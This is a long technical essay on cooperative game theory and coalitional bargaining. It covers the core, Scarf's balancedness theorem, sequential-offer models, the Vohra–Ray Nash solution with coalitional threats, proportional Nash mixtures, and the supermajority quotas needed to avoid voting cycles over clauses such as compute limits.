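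The core doesn't determine how the ten veto players would share the unit. Uchiyama adds a bargaining model in which randomly chosen countries make proposals, and finds that each veto player's share approaches a tenth as the countries become more patient.

These figures come from applying a model to a real network, and nobody has observed the ten economies collecting such gains. Common membership in a treaty also doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects contradictions. The fixed prize for reaching a target is artificial too, so Uchiyama considers a second version in which the gain grows with the gap. In that version, the losses that each economy could inflict by staying out add up to 17.0, while the total gain is 0.97, so no division could give every economy more than 5.7% of the loss it could inflict.

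The rule for entry into force may matter more than the division. Uchiyama designed a package of 50 further checks involving 47 economies. The participants would together be willing to pay up to 92% of its value if it takes effect only when every signatory ratifies, but at most 14% if it takes effect among whoever ratifies, since each could then refuse and still benefit from the others' checks.

The all-or-nothing rule restores a pure bargaining problem by preventing smaller groups from acting on their own. This works only if the countries can't renegotiate the terms. If they can, Uchiyama's results imply that the veto players will claim the whole surplus.

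### A cycle without side payments

Cycles can also occur when nobody can pay anybody. Vohra and Ray give a three-party version of the roommate problem, in which people choose partners to share with:

- Parties 1 and 2 can get 3 and 2 respectively.
- Parties 2 and 3 can get 3 and 2 respectively.
- Parties 3 and 1 can get 3 and 2 respectively.

A party that acts alone gets 0. Party 1 would rather share with party 2, party 2 with party 3, and party 3 with party 1. All three together can choose among the payoff lists (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3).

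If the three parties choose (3, 2, 1), parties 2 and 3 leave and raise their payoffs from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2. Parties 3 and 1 can block (1, 3, 2) in the same way, and parties 1 and 2 can block (2, 1, 3). The core is therefore empty, although the payoffs total 6 in each three-way agreement and only 5 in each agreement between two parties.

This cycle needs three parties who can each pair with either of the others. Biró and Fleiner's *Fractional Solutions for NTU-Games* describes a condition on the possible coalitions that guarantees a non-empty core whatever the payoffs are. The condition holds, for example, if the parties fall into two groups and every useful coalition is a pair with one member from each.

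### Scarf's theorem

Without side payments, a coalition has no single total to multiply by a weight, so Herbert Scarf defined balance differently in *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967). A game with non-transferable utility is balanced if, for every balanced family of coalitions, the grand coalition can achieve a list of payoffs whenever each coalition in the family could give its own members their payoffs in that list. Scarf proved that every balanced game has a non-empty core.

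The roommate game fails this test at (2, 2, 2). Each pair could give both its members at least 2, but no three-way agreement gives everyone 2.

A lottery that picks each three-way agreement with probability 1/3 would fix that, because everyone would expect 2 units and the game would become balanced. The lottery is in the core because only one member of each pair would gain by leaving, while the other would be no better off. But it is only just stable, and after the draw two parties would again want to leave together. With side payments, even the lottery would fail, since a pair could split its 5 units evenly and get 2.5 each.

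The proof first finds a payoff list that no coalition can improve on for all its members and that every coalition in some balanced family can achieve. Such a list exists whether or not the game is balanced. If the game is balanced, the grand coalition can also achieve the list, so the list is in the core.

Scarf carried out the first step with an algorithm. Shapley and Vohra (1991) recount in *On Kakutani's fixed point theorem, the K-K-M-S theorem and the core* that he approximated each coalition's possibilities by a finite number of payoff lists and searched them with a version of the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear programmes. His version used only the order of each party's payoffs.

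Shapley and Vohra replaced the search with a fixed-point theorem. They follow each direction of increasing payoffs to the edge of what coalitions can achieve, and note which coalitions can achieve the point they reach. The theorem guarantees that at some point on the edge, these coalitions form a balanced family. In the roommate game, (2, 2, 2) is such a point, and the three pairs are the family.

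Biró and Fleiner interpret the first step as a part-time arrangement. Each party divides its time among coalitions, and every coalition that could spend more time together has a member who has already filled its time with options it likes at least as well. In the roommate game, each pair would spend half the time together. Balancedness is needed only to turn this arrangement into one full-time agreement.

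### Why balancedness is not necessary, and an exact condition

With side payments, a game has a non-empty core exactly when it is balanced. Without them, a game can be unbalanced and still have a non-empty core. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core* (Predtetchinski and Herings, 2004) discusses an example by Louis Billera. Parties 1 and 2 can divide 2 units freely as a pair. All three together can give parties 1 and 2 at most 1 each and party 3 nothing, and no other coalition can give anyone more than 0.

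The outcome (1, 1, 0) is in the core because the pair {1, 2} can share at most 2. But the game is not balanced. The pair {1, 2} and party 3 alone form a balanced family, and acting separately they can achieve (2, 0, 0), which the grand coalition can't. This doesn't make (1, 1, 0) unstable, since party 2 would never leave it for (2, 0, 0).

Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007), in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, trace the problem to the weights. Scarf's condition treats the members of a coalition as if they could exchange utility one for one, which may be impossible in a game without transfers. Billera allowed other exchange rates, but kept them fixed for each coalition, and no fixed rates work in his example.

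Predtetchinski and Herings let the rates depend on the payoffs under discussion. Their condition uses a rule Π that assigns the members of each coalition non-negative weights that add to 1. For a given payoff list x, the rule may allow several choices of weights, but these must form a convex set and must not jump as x changes (formally, the rule has a closed graph).

The game is Π-balanced if the grand coalition can achieve every payoff list x for which some family of coalitions meets two conditions. Each coalition in the family can give its members their payoffs in x, and some weighted average of the coalitions' member weights under Π(x) equals the grand coalition's member weights. The core is non-empty if and only if the game is Π-balanced for at least one such rule. Scarf's condition is the special case in which all members of a coalition always have equal weights.

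In Billera's example, the rule can give the three parties equal weights in the grand coalition and, at (2, 0, 0), give party 2 more weight than party 1 within their pair. Party 1 then needs extra weight from another coalition to make up the difference. Only party 1 alone or parties 1 and 3 together could supply it, and neither can give party 1 a payoff of 2. So (2, 0, 0) no longer counts against the game.

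This condition is exact but hard to use as a test. To prove that it is necessary, Predtetchinski and Herings build the rule from an outcome they already know to be in the core. For a game whose core is unknown, finding a suitable rule may be as hard as finding a core outcome.

### How much leaving has to cost

An empty core may matter little if coalitions lose enough by leaving. Suppose each coalition that leaves loses an amount c, perhaps through delay, legal costs or a penalty. A pair in the first game can then secure only 0.8 − c. Equal division gives each pair 2/3, so no pair gains by leaving if c is at least 2/15, or about 0.13. If c is smaller, some pair gains by leaving under any division, because the two smallest shares never add up to more than 2/3. The divisions that no coalition can gain by leaving, after subtracting this loss, form an *approximate core*.

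If the two departing parties split the cost equally, each bears 1/15, a fifth of what it would get by staying. An outsider could achieve the same thing by adding 0.2 units to the three-way agreement, enough to pay each party 0.4.

With more parties, a larger loss from departing is needed to keep an equal split stable. If any majority of five parties can secure 0.8, departing must lose each coalition at least 0.2, which is a third of each departing party's equal share. With 101 parties, the minimum loss is 58% of that share, and it approaches 60% as the number of parties grows.

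Without side payments, an exit cost for just one party may be enough to hold an agreement together. In the roommate game, parties 2 and 3 can each gain 1 by leaving the agreement (3, 2, 1) together, and no other pair wants to leave. An exit cost of 1 for party 2 would prevent this even if party 3 could leave without one, because party 3 could not compensate party 2 and would have no one else to leave with.

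## Three partners who may leave in pairs

The core is empty when any two of three parties can secure 0.8 of a possible 1 unit, but real negotiations still reach some outcome. To predict that outcome, theorists have modelled the offers that parties make to one another and amended Nash's solution to allow for groups that can leave.

### Three cakes, of which only one can be shared

In *Bargaining and coalitions* (1985), the economist Ken Binmore posed the problem simply. Each pair among three players controls the division of its own cake, but only one of the three cakes can be shared. Which pair will share its cake, and how much will each player get?

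Binmore thought a bargaining solution should also be the result of at least one plausible game with explicit moves, and he defended a version of the Nash solution for the three cakes on that basis. In *Odd Man Out*, Houba and Bennett (1997) later analysed such a game, in which the players make proposals and the talks may break down. They found that it always has one stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody's plans depend on past offers, and worked out when it has no other equilibrium.

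Burguet and Caminal (2012), in *Simultaneous Nash Bargaining with Consistent Beliefs*, give an answer that is easy to calculate. Each pair splits its cake by the Nash solution, and each player's fallback is what that player would expect from the other negotiations if this one failed. These expectations must be compatible. If players 1 and 2 fail to agree, player 3 can join only one of them, so they can't both count on a deal with player 3. An earlier theory by Bennett had allowed both to count on that deal.

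| Cake of 1 and 2 | Cake of 1 and 3 | Cake of 2 and 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 2 share, 5 each |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 and 2 share, 7 for player 1 and 3 for player 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | Any pair may share; a player in the pair gets 6 (player 1), 4 (player 2) or 2 (player 3) |

With cakes of 10, 4 and 3, player 3 can't offer anyone as much as 5, so players 1 and 2 ignore player 3. If player 3 could offer player 1 up to 7, player 2 would have to match that. With cakes of 10, 8 and 6, each player gets the same amount from either partner. Players 1 and 2 share with probability 6/11, players 1 and 3 with probability 3/11, and players 2 and 3 with probability 2/11.

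### Who makes the next offer

Adding a three-way deal makes the order of moves more important. Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993) studied sequential offers in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*. One party names a coalition and proposes a division of its total. The other members answer in turn. If they all accept, the coalition leaves with its total and the remaining parties continue bargaining. Otherwise, the first party to refuse makes the next proposal. Each round of delay multiplies all payoffs by a discount factor δ, which is close to 1 if the parties are patient.

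In the game where any pair can secure 0.8, a party about to propose can expect some amount m. A partner that refuses will propose next, so it accepts any offer of at least δm. A party that proposes a pair therefore keeps 0.8 − δm. Setting this equal to m gives m = 0.8/(1 + δ), which approaches 0.4 as δ approaches 1. A party that proposed a three-way deal would have to give two partners δm each and would keep only about 0.2. So two parties leave at once with about 0.4 each, the third gets nothing, and 0.2 units go to waste.

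Delay is also possible. Suppose that any two of parties 2, 3 and 4 can make 1 unit together, that party 1 can make 0.5 with any one of them, and that larger groups can do no better than the pairs inside them. If party 1 has to open the talks, it would have to give a partner about the whole 0.5 they can make together, because each of the others can get about that much by refusing and proposing to someone else. Party 1 does better by making an offer it knows will fail. Two of the others then pair up, and party 1 splits 0.5 with the one who remains.

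Chatterjee and colleagues found that if a stationary equilibrium is efficient, its payoffs approach a point in the core as the parties become more patient. Such an equilibrium exists for patient parties if the game is strictly convex, meaning that a newcomer always adds more to a larger coalition. The payoffs then approach the most equal division in the core.

Akira Okada instead chose the proposer at random. As Nieva (2015) describes the procedure in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution with Simultaneous Payoff Demands*, every party that hasn't yet joined a coalition has an equal chance of proposing in each round. A proposer has no reason to delay, because the parties' expected payoffs can't add up to more than the grand coalition's total. The proposer can therefore always offer the others what they would expect from waiting and still gain what the delay would have lost.

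In the 0.8 game, a pair still leaves, but the proposer does much better. Before the draw, each party expects 0.8/3, or about 0.27, so it would accept that much from a proposer, who keeps about 0.53. Montero (2021) observes more generally that random proposers tend to have a large advantage, while a fixed rule of order tends to favour the responders. Neither procedure is always more efficient.

In Okada's procedure, all three parties reach a deal together no matter who proposes, if equal division is in the core and the parties are patient enough. Nieva replaced the offers with simultaneous demands and showed that the parties then divide equally if and only if equal division is in the core, even if they are impatient.

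These predictions assume stationary behaviour, and real bargainers often depart from it. In a related game where any two of three parties can take the whole unit, the stationary prediction is that the proposer's partner gets δ/3 and the third party gets nothing. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski note in *Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining* that laboratory subjects often make different offers and sometimes take longer to agree.

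The waste in the 0.8 game also depends on the pair leaving permanently. *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998) considers coalitions that can renegotiate their agreements. If the pair could return as a bloc and split the missing 0.2 evenly with the third party, the final payoffs would be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Nothing would be wasted, but each party would still have a strong reason to join the first pair.

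### The core outcome with the largest Nash product

In *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, Compte and Jehiel (2010) defined their solution as the core outcome with the largest Nash product, which is the product of the parties' payoffs. They also used random proposers, but in their model the game ends once one team forms.

Suppose parties 1 and 2 can produce 0.8 together, all three parties can produce 1, and no other pair can produce anything. The core requires parties 1 and 2 to get at least 0.8 between them, so Compte and Jehiel's solution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). In their bargaining game, each party would get 1/3 on average if everyone always proposed the three-way deal. Parties 1 and 2 hold party 3 down to 0.2 by sometimes proposing a deal without it. They do this in about 7% of their proposals if each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 5%, and in about 1.5% if it reduces it by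 1%. The loss from these two-party deals disappears as the parties become more patient.

Compte and Jehiel showed that any efficient stationary equilibrium must approach their solution in this way. But such an equilibrium may not exist, even if the core is non-empty.

For example, suppose that all three parties together could make 1 unit from a single project. Party 1 or party 2 could make 0.45 from it alone, and no pair could make more than that. The division with the largest Nash product in the core is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). To hold party 3 down to 0.1, party 1 or party 2 would sometimes have to go ahead alone. But when party 1 does so, party 2 also gets nothing, so the threat weakens parties 1 and 2 as well as party 3.

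When the parties are very patient, the game has an equilibrium in which parties 1 and 2, when chosen to propose, each take the project alone about 23% of the time. Each expects only about 0.37, less than it could make alone, because the other may go first. Party 3 expects 0.18, and about 8% of the possible gain is lost.

### Why coalitional threats act only as limits

Vohra and Ray derived a solution from axioms, as Nash did. In the latest version of their paper, from April 2025, a game has a set of feasible outcomes, a disagreement payoff for each party, and a set of threats for each subcoalition. A threat is a list of payoffs that the subcoalition's members could get by leaving. The solution selects one or more of the outcomes that no threat blocks.

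Three of the axioms adapt Nash's invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and efficiency. Invariance covers the threats as well as the outcomes. Independence requires that when outcomes are removed but the threats stay the same, the solution keeps any of its choices that remain available. Efficiency applies only to games with two feasible outcomes, and it rules one out if the other is better for some parties and worse for none. A fourth axiom requires a form of continuity, so that if a series of games approaches a limiting game and the solution's choices in the series approach some outcome, the solution includes that outcome in the limiting game.

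The fifth axiom, the expansion axiom, is new. Suppose that only two outcomes, x and y, are feasible, that no threat blocks either of them, and that the solution includes x. Set the disagreement payoffs to 0 and keep the threats fixed. There must then be factors above 1, one for each party and possibly different, such that the solution still includes the enlarged x when each party's payoffs in both outcomes are multiplied by its factor.

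Theorem 1 states that a solution satisfies all five axioms exactly when it chooses the unblocked outcomes with the largest value of

(x₁ − d₁)^γ₁ × (x₂ − d₂)^γ₂ × … × (xₙ − dₙ)^γₙ

for some positive numbers γ₁, …, γₙ, which represent bargaining strength. If the solution also treats parties in interchangeable positions alike in pure bargaining problems, these numbers are all equal, and the expression can be replaced by the ordinary Nash product.

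The solution therefore subtracts individual disagreement payoffs, as Nash's does, but uses coalitional threats only to rule out outcomes. If a subcoalition's best alternative improves but still gives it no reason to leave the agreement, the agreement stays the same.

The proof uses the expansion axiom to shrink the threats. Enlarging the outcomes while the threats stay fixed is equivalent, after a change of units, to shrinking the threats while the outcomes stay fixed. Repeating this step and applying the axiom against jumps removes the threats altogether. So if a solution selects one unblocked outcome over another, that outcome must also be among the outcomes it selects in a pure bargaining problem, where the solution maximizes the Nash product.

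Vohra and Ray give an example of a rule that the axiom excludes. Parties 1 and 2 can leave with payoffs of (6, 0) or (0, 6), so the rule subtracts 1 unit from each of their payoffs before multiplying all three parties' amounts. It ranks (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4) equally, since 2 × 2 × 1 = 1 × 1 × 4. If all payoffs double, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, so the rule selects only the second outcome. The same happens for every other enlargement, which violates the axiom.

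Vohra and Ray call the expansion axiom natural and weak. Someone who thinks that threats should raise a party's share could reasonably disagree. On that view, a fixed threat should matter less as the payoffs from agreement grow, and a tie unsurprisingly breaks in favour of the party without the threat. The axiom makes precise what such a person has to reject, but it probably won't change their mind.

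### Threats that a group would carry out

Theorem 1 takes the threats as given. But a group that threatens to leave would have to divide its own gains, and some of its members might then leave too. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, had already argued that a threat isn't credible if the group making it would itself split. Their newer theory also requires each group to divide its gains using the same solution as the grand coalition.

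Credible threats are worked out from the smallest coalitions upwards. A single party can threaten to take what it can get alone. A pair can threaten only the division with the largest Nash product among those that neither member would leave. A group of three has to respect the threats of its pairs and single members, and its own solution becomes its threat within larger groups. If every division would make some smaller group leave, the larger group has no credible threat.

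Theorem 2 gives a shortcut when every coalition's feasible set is convex, meaning that a mixture of any two feasible payoff lists is also feasible. We can then use each subcoalition's ordinary Nash solution as its threat and ignore the groups inside it. If a smaller group would break up that Nash solution, the threat is empty, but the smaller group has a credible threat that gives its members even more, so it would block the original outcome itself.

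When utility is transferable, bargaining strength is equal and disagreement payoffs are set to 0, the ordinary Nash solution of a coalition is equal division. The test is therefore that no coalition S may have every member getting less than v(S) divided by the number of its members.

In the 0.8 game, each pair's threat is (0.4, 0.4). No two parties may both get less than 0.4, so at least two must get 0.4 or more, which leaves at most 0.2 for the third. The Nash product is largest when two parties get 0.4 each and the third gets 0.2, so the solution consists of the three divisions of this form. The core is empty, but under this solution all three parties can stay together and produce the full unit. The theory doesn't determine which of them gets 0.2.

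Theorem 3 generalises this result. If utility is transferable, bargaining strengths don't change from one coalition to another, and splitting up can't increase the total, the grand coalition always has an efficient solution. Vohra and Ray state the last condition for two separate groups at a time, but their proof needs it for any number of groups. Suppose three parties could each make 0.5 alone, any pair could make nothing, and all three together could make 1. The condition would hold for any two groups, but the parties could not all get the 0.5 they need to stay.

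The proof builds the agreement step by step. When bargaining strengths are equal, it finds the coalition with the highest total per member and gives each member that amount. It repeats this with the remaining parties until nobody is left, then adds any further amount the grand coalition can produce. No group can then offer all its members more by dividing its total equally. If one could, its total per member would exceed that of the first chosen coalition to include any of its members, so the procedure would have chosen that group instead.

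This argument works because equal division makes every member of a coalition rank it the same way, by its total per member. Without transfers, the members may rank it differently. In the three-party roommate game, where each pair's members get fixed payoffs of 3 and 2, no pair is the best option for both its members, so the procedure cannot start. Each pair's only useful payoff list is also a credible threat, since neither member would give it up for 0, and every three-way agreement has a pair that blocks it. Parties 1 and 2 could end up with (3, 2, 0), although (3, 2, 1) would give them the same payoffs.

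### Should an unused threat raise a party's share?

Suppose all three parties together can produce 1 unit, parties 1 and 2 can secure 0.5 as a pair, and no other subcoalition can secure anything. Equal division gives parties 1 and 2 2/3 between them, so they have no reason to leave, and the constrained Nash solution is 1/3 each. The Shapley value is about (0.417, 0.417, 0.167), because party 3 adds 0.5 if it arrives last and nothing otherwise.

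Burguet and Caminal get the same result as the Shapley value here but derive it differently. They start from what each party would expect if the three-way talks failed. Parties 1 and 2 would then share 0.5, so the fallbacks are 0.25, 0.25 and 0. All three parties together create the remaining 0.5, and each gets a third of it.

The table compares the solutions in three games where all three parties can produce 1 unit and single parties can produce nothing.

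| | Only 1 and 2 can secure 0.5 | Only 1 and 2 can secure 0.8 | Any pair can secure 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compte and Jehiel | 1/3 each | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | None, since the core is empty |
| Vohra and Ray | 1/3 each | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 in any order |
| Burguet and Caminal | 0.417, 0.417, 0.167 | 0.467, 0.467, 0.067 | 1/3 each |
| Shapley value | 0.417, 0.417, 0.167 | 0.467, 0.467, 0.067 | 1/3 each |

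*Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra 2024), an earlier version of Vohra and Ray's paper, draws on work by Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton to argue that unused threats shouldn't count. Suppose that two people are dividing 1 unit and one of them could get 0.4 elsewhere. If that person first received 0.4 and the rest were split equally, they would end up with 0.7. But their threat to leave isn't credible if they are offered an equal split, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The outside offer should matter only if it is above 0.5. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested this in a 1989 experiment, and Ray and Vohra cite the results as support. The experiment tested outside options for individuals, however, not for groups.

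The argument assumes that a party uses its outside option only by choosing to leave. In Burguet and Caminal's bargaining game, three-way talks can also break down by chance, after which only pairs can make deals. Parties 1 and 2 would then get 0.25 each whether or not they had wanted to leave. If the parties fear breakdown most, party 3 has more reason to settle than the others, and they can use this to get a larger share. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Value*, a party whose proposal fails may have to drop out. This procedure also leads to the Shapley value when utility is transferable.

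So both views can be right, for different negotiations. If the main harm from disagreement is delay, and the pair has to give up on a three-way deal before it can earn anything, an alternative worth 0.5 gives parties 1 and 2 little leverage. If a crisis or an election might end the talks and leave the pair to cooperate without party 3, they can reasonably ask for more than 1/3 each. A theory based only on who would choose to leave does not distinguish these two cases.

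Vohra and Ray also question the idea that fairness requires deducting outside options before dividing the rest. Their solution instead makes the division as equal as possible without giving any group a reason to leave. They prove that, with transferable utility and equal bargaining strength, it always belongs to the constrained egalitarian solution that Bhaskar Dutta and Ray proposed in 1989.

### If the breakaway group divides its gains differently

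The weakest part of Vohra and Ray's theory is probably the assumption that a breakaway group would use the Nash rule. In the game where only parties 1 and 2 can secure 0.8, their solution can give party 1 0.4 and party 2 only 0.3. Both could gain by leaving and splitting the 0.8 into 0.45 and 0.35. The theory excludes this because it assumes the pair would split the 0.8 equally after leaving, so party 1 would gain nothing. The grand coalition can therefore keep the pair from leaving by satisfying just one of the two.

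Suppose an employer can make 0.8 with either of two workers and 1 with both, and the workers can make nothing without the employer. Compte and Jehiel's solution gives the employer 0.6 and each worker 0.2, the most a worker can get in the core. Vohra and Ray's solution gives the employer only 0.4 and each worker 0.3. The employer could threaten to dismiss one worker, offer the other 0.35 and keep 0.45. According to the theory, this threat is not credible because the remaining worker would then bargain for an equal split of the 0.8.

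That could happen if the worker had no contract and the employer could no longer hire the other worker. But if the employer and the worker can sign a binding contract for 0.35 in advance, the threat is real. Vohra and Ray assume that coalitions can make binding agreements, so it is hard to see why a group about to leave couldn't first agree on how to divide its payoff. In the game where any pair can secure 0.8, such a contract would bring back the instability, because a party with 0.2 could offer one of the others 0.45 and keep 0.35.

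Vohra and Ray also leave out moves in which some members of a breakaway group join parties outside it, though they plan to include them in later work. If such moves were allowed, a party that left for 0.45 might have to worry that its new partner would soon get a better offer from the party they left behind.

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly may have other reasons to stay. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) model arrangements in which the promise of rewards or the threat of punishments in later rounds deters coalitions from blocking. In the 0.8 game, a party with a share of 0.4 might turn down 0.45 in this round if the others would then leave it out in the next.

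## A hundred participants choosing one rule

Suppose that a hundred participants have to choose between two rules. Sixty want rule A and forty want rule B. Each gets 1 from the rule they want, and 0 from the other rule or from having no agreement. They can also mix the rules, by drawing lots or by applying each rule part of the time. If A has weight p, the Nash product is

p⁶⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰

This is largest at p = 0.6, so the Nash solution gives each supporter of A 0.6 and each supporter of B 0.4.

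Whether anyone blocks this mixture depends on what groups are allowed to do. If any majority can impose its choice, the sixty choose A outright and get 1 each. A is then the only outcome in the core, because every majority includes at least 11 supporters of A, who cannot do better than A. The forty get nothing, like player 3 in Roth's game.

Now suppose a group controls only a share of the decision equal to its share of the membership. The sixty can have A 60% of the time and the forty can have B 40% of the time, which is what the mixture already gives them. To improve on the mixture for all its members, a group drawn from both sides would need more than 60% for A and more than 40% for B, which adds up to more than the whole decision. So no group can block the mixture. It is the only outcome in the core, because any other mixture would give one side less than it could secure by itself.

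### Why no group gains with a proportional share

The Nash solution is stable in this way for any number of participants and rules. Fain, Goel and Munagala proved this in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016) for communities that divide a public budget among projects. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin gave a short proof in *Fair mixing* (2017) for participants who either like or dislike each outcome, and their argument also works for other non-negative utilities.

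Let x be the Nash mixture and u_i(x) the utility that participant i gets from it. Assume that everyone gets something from x, that no utility is negative, and that a participant's utility from a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of the rules in it. Take any other mixture y and move a small fraction ε of the weight from x to y. This multiplies participant i's utility by

1 + ε × (u_i(y)/u_i(x) − 1)

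For every y, the average of u_i(y)/u_i(x) over all participants is at most 1. If it were more than 1, a small enough move from x toward y would raise the product of all the utilities, but x already has the largest product.

Suppose a group with a fraction s of the participants could gain by using its share of the decision on y. Each member would get s × u_i(y), which would be more than u_i(x), so each member's ratio u_i(y)/u_i(x) would be above 1/s. Nobody's ratio is negative, so the average over all participants would be above s × 1/s = 1. That is impossible, so no group can block x.

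The proof also covers participants with unequal power. Each participant has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and each utility is raised to its participant's weight before the utilities are multiplied. No group can then gain with a share of the decision equal to its total weight. A large state, for example, could have a weight of 0.3.

Fain and colleagues reached their result through the Lindahl equilibrium, an idea from the economics of public goods. All participants have the same budget, but each faces hypothetical personal prices, set so that everyone would choose the same mixture. In the example, each participant has a budget of 1/100. Supporters of A face a price of 1/60 for a full unit of A and 0 for B, so they can afford 0.6 of A. Supporters of B face a price of 1/40 for a full unit of B, so they can afford 0.4. Duncan Foley proved in 1970 that such an equilibrium is in the core,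 and Fain and colleagues showed that it coincides with the Nash solution when utilities are linear.

Proportional power can lead to a compromise instead of giving each side its own rule part of the time. Suppose there is also a rule C that gives everyone 2/3. The Nash solution then gives C all the weight. If the sixty used their share on A, they would get only 0.6 each, less than the 2/3 they get from C. If majorities could impose their choice, the sixty would still insist on A.

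### Where the result fails

The proof assumes that 40% of a decision is worth 40% of the whole. This is reasonable for lotteries if participants care about expected utility, but time shares and budgets may have diminishing returns. Suppose B's supporters get the square root of B's weight instead of the weight itself. The Nash solution then gives A 0.75 and B 0.25, because the forty gain relatively little from extra weight. Each of them gets √0.25 = 0.5, but with their proportional share they could get √0.4, or about 0.63, so they block. The mixture of 0.6 and 0.4 is still stable but no longer the Nash solution. Fain and colleagues give a different formula that finds a core mixture in many such cases.

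The result also assumes that a group that takes its share of the decision gets nothing from what the others do with theirs. Suppose that 99 participants want only A, while the last gets 1 from A and 2 from B. The Nash solution is to choose A all the time. If the last participant used a 1% share to choose B and lost access to A, they would get only 0.02. But if they still benefited from A while the others kept it in force for the remaining 99% of the time, they would get 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01, which is more than the 1 they get from the Nash solution.

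That participant could get the same result by pretending to get nothing from A. Fain and colleagues give an example in which lying has a much larger effect. In it, 98 participants are indifferent between A and B, one gets 2 from A and 1 from B, and another gets 1 from A and 2 from B. The Nash solution is an even mixture. If the participant who prefers B claims to value only B, B gets all the weight, however many indifferent participants there are. Aziz and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem that no efficient rule can both prevent participants from gaining by such lies and guarantee each of n participants a utility of at least 1/n.

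In practice, proportional and majority power may often lead to similar choices. Fain and colleagues computed core allocations for seven real budget votes, with between 200 and 3,000 voters each. After rounding, nearly all of these allocations funded the same projects as a simple count of votes per dollar. This may be because voters' preferences for different projects were roughly independent, so no large minority consistently wanted different things from the majority. Blocs of states or firms probably disagree more consistently than residents choosing between bike lanes and free wifi.

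### Majorities and several clauses

Majority power leads to a stable choice between two rules, but it may not with three, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose that 34 participants rank the rules A, B, C, another 33 rank them B, C, A, and the last 33 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 67 to 33, and C beats A by 66 to 34. Whichever rule is chosen, a majority prefers another and blocks it, so the core is empty.

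The same thing can happen when participants vote on a constraint set one clause at a time. Suppose there are three possible clauses and three groups of about equal size. Each clause leaves one group worse off by 3 and each of the other two better off by 1.

| Clauses in force | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| First and second | −2 | −2 | 2 |
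| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Groups 2 and 3 vote for the first clause. Groups 1 and 3 then add the second, and groups 1 and 2 add the third. Everyone would then be better off with no clauses, and if they repeal all three, the cycle can start again.

A larger quota can prevent cycles. The *Nakamura number* of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that a stable choice exists for every possible set of rankings if and only if there are fewer options than this number. For simple majority rule the number is 3, except with four voters, so the rule guarantees a stable choice only when there are no more than two options. If some participant has a veto, that participant belongs to every winning coalition, and a stable choice is guaranteed for any finite number of options.

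Suppose that 75 of the hundred participants are enough to impose a choice. Four coalitions that each leave out a different quarter of the participants have no common member, so the Nakamura number is 4. Four options can then produce a cycle. If four groups of 25 rank them ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 75 to 25. With a quota of 76, any four winning coalitions share a member, so four options cannot produce a cycle.

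### Clauses that set a limit

Some clauses set a level, such as the computing power a developer may use or the length of a test, so participants can compromise on a value in between. Suppose they are setting two such levels, so that each possible agreement is a point on a plane. Three groups of about equal size have favourite points that form a triangle with sides of length 1, and each group wants the agreement to be as close as possible to its own favourite.

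No agreement among the three groups is stable if any two of them can impose a change. Each pair of groups has a line through its two favourite points. No point is on all three lines, so any agreement is off at least one of them. Moving the agreement straight towards that line brings it closer to both favourite points, so those two groups can always gain by changing it.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, except in special cases, a series of majority votes can lead from any agreement to any other when there are at least two issues and participants care about distance in this way. In the triangle, suppose the talks start at the centre, about 0.58 from each favourite. Two groups will accept a point directly across the line between their favourites if it is slightly closer to that line than the current agreement. After three such votes, by groups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, the agreement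 can be about 1.5, 2.1 and 1.2 from the three favourites. All three groups are then much worse off than at the start, although a majority approved every step.

This worst case would occur only if someone chose the proposals carefully and the participants didn't look ahead. Later research found that simple elimination votes almost always end near the centre of the participants' positions. But McKelvey's theorem means that whoever controls the order of proposals could have a great deal of power.

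Greenberg (1979) showed in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* that, with d issues, a quota guarantees a stable choice exactly when it is more than d/(d + 1) of the participants. This assumes that the possible agreements form a convex set, so that participants can choose any compromise between two agreements, and that preferences are convex and continuous. The triangle shows why two issues need more than two thirds. With three issues, four equal groups can have their favourite agreements at the corners of a triangular pyramid. No agreement is on all four faces at once, so some three groups, 75% of the participants, can always gain by moving it straight towards the face between their favourites.

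Greenberg also gives the quota for a finite number of options T, which has to be more than (T − 1)/T. A list of c yes-or-no clauses allows 2ᶜ different combinations, so the quota rises much faster if participants can have any preferences over these combinations:

| Number of clauses | Votes needed out of 100, adjustable limits | Votes needed out of 100, yes-or-no clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
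| 2 | 67 | 76 |
| 3 | 76 | 88 |
| 5 | 84 | 97 |
| 7 | 88 | 100 |
| 10 | 91 | 100 |

With ten separate limits, it takes a quota of about 91% to guarantee that some version of the constraint set is safe from amendment. With seven or more yes-or-no clauses, a hundred participants would need unanimity for the same guarantee. These quotas cover the worst case, and many actual patterns of preferences would be stable with a lower quota.

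High quotas also protect bad agreements. If all three groups in the earlier example had to consent to any change, the first clause would stay in force by itself, although it harms group 1 more than it benefits the other two combined. A quota controls only changes to the shared text, so it does not stop a bloc from leaving and operating under its own rules.

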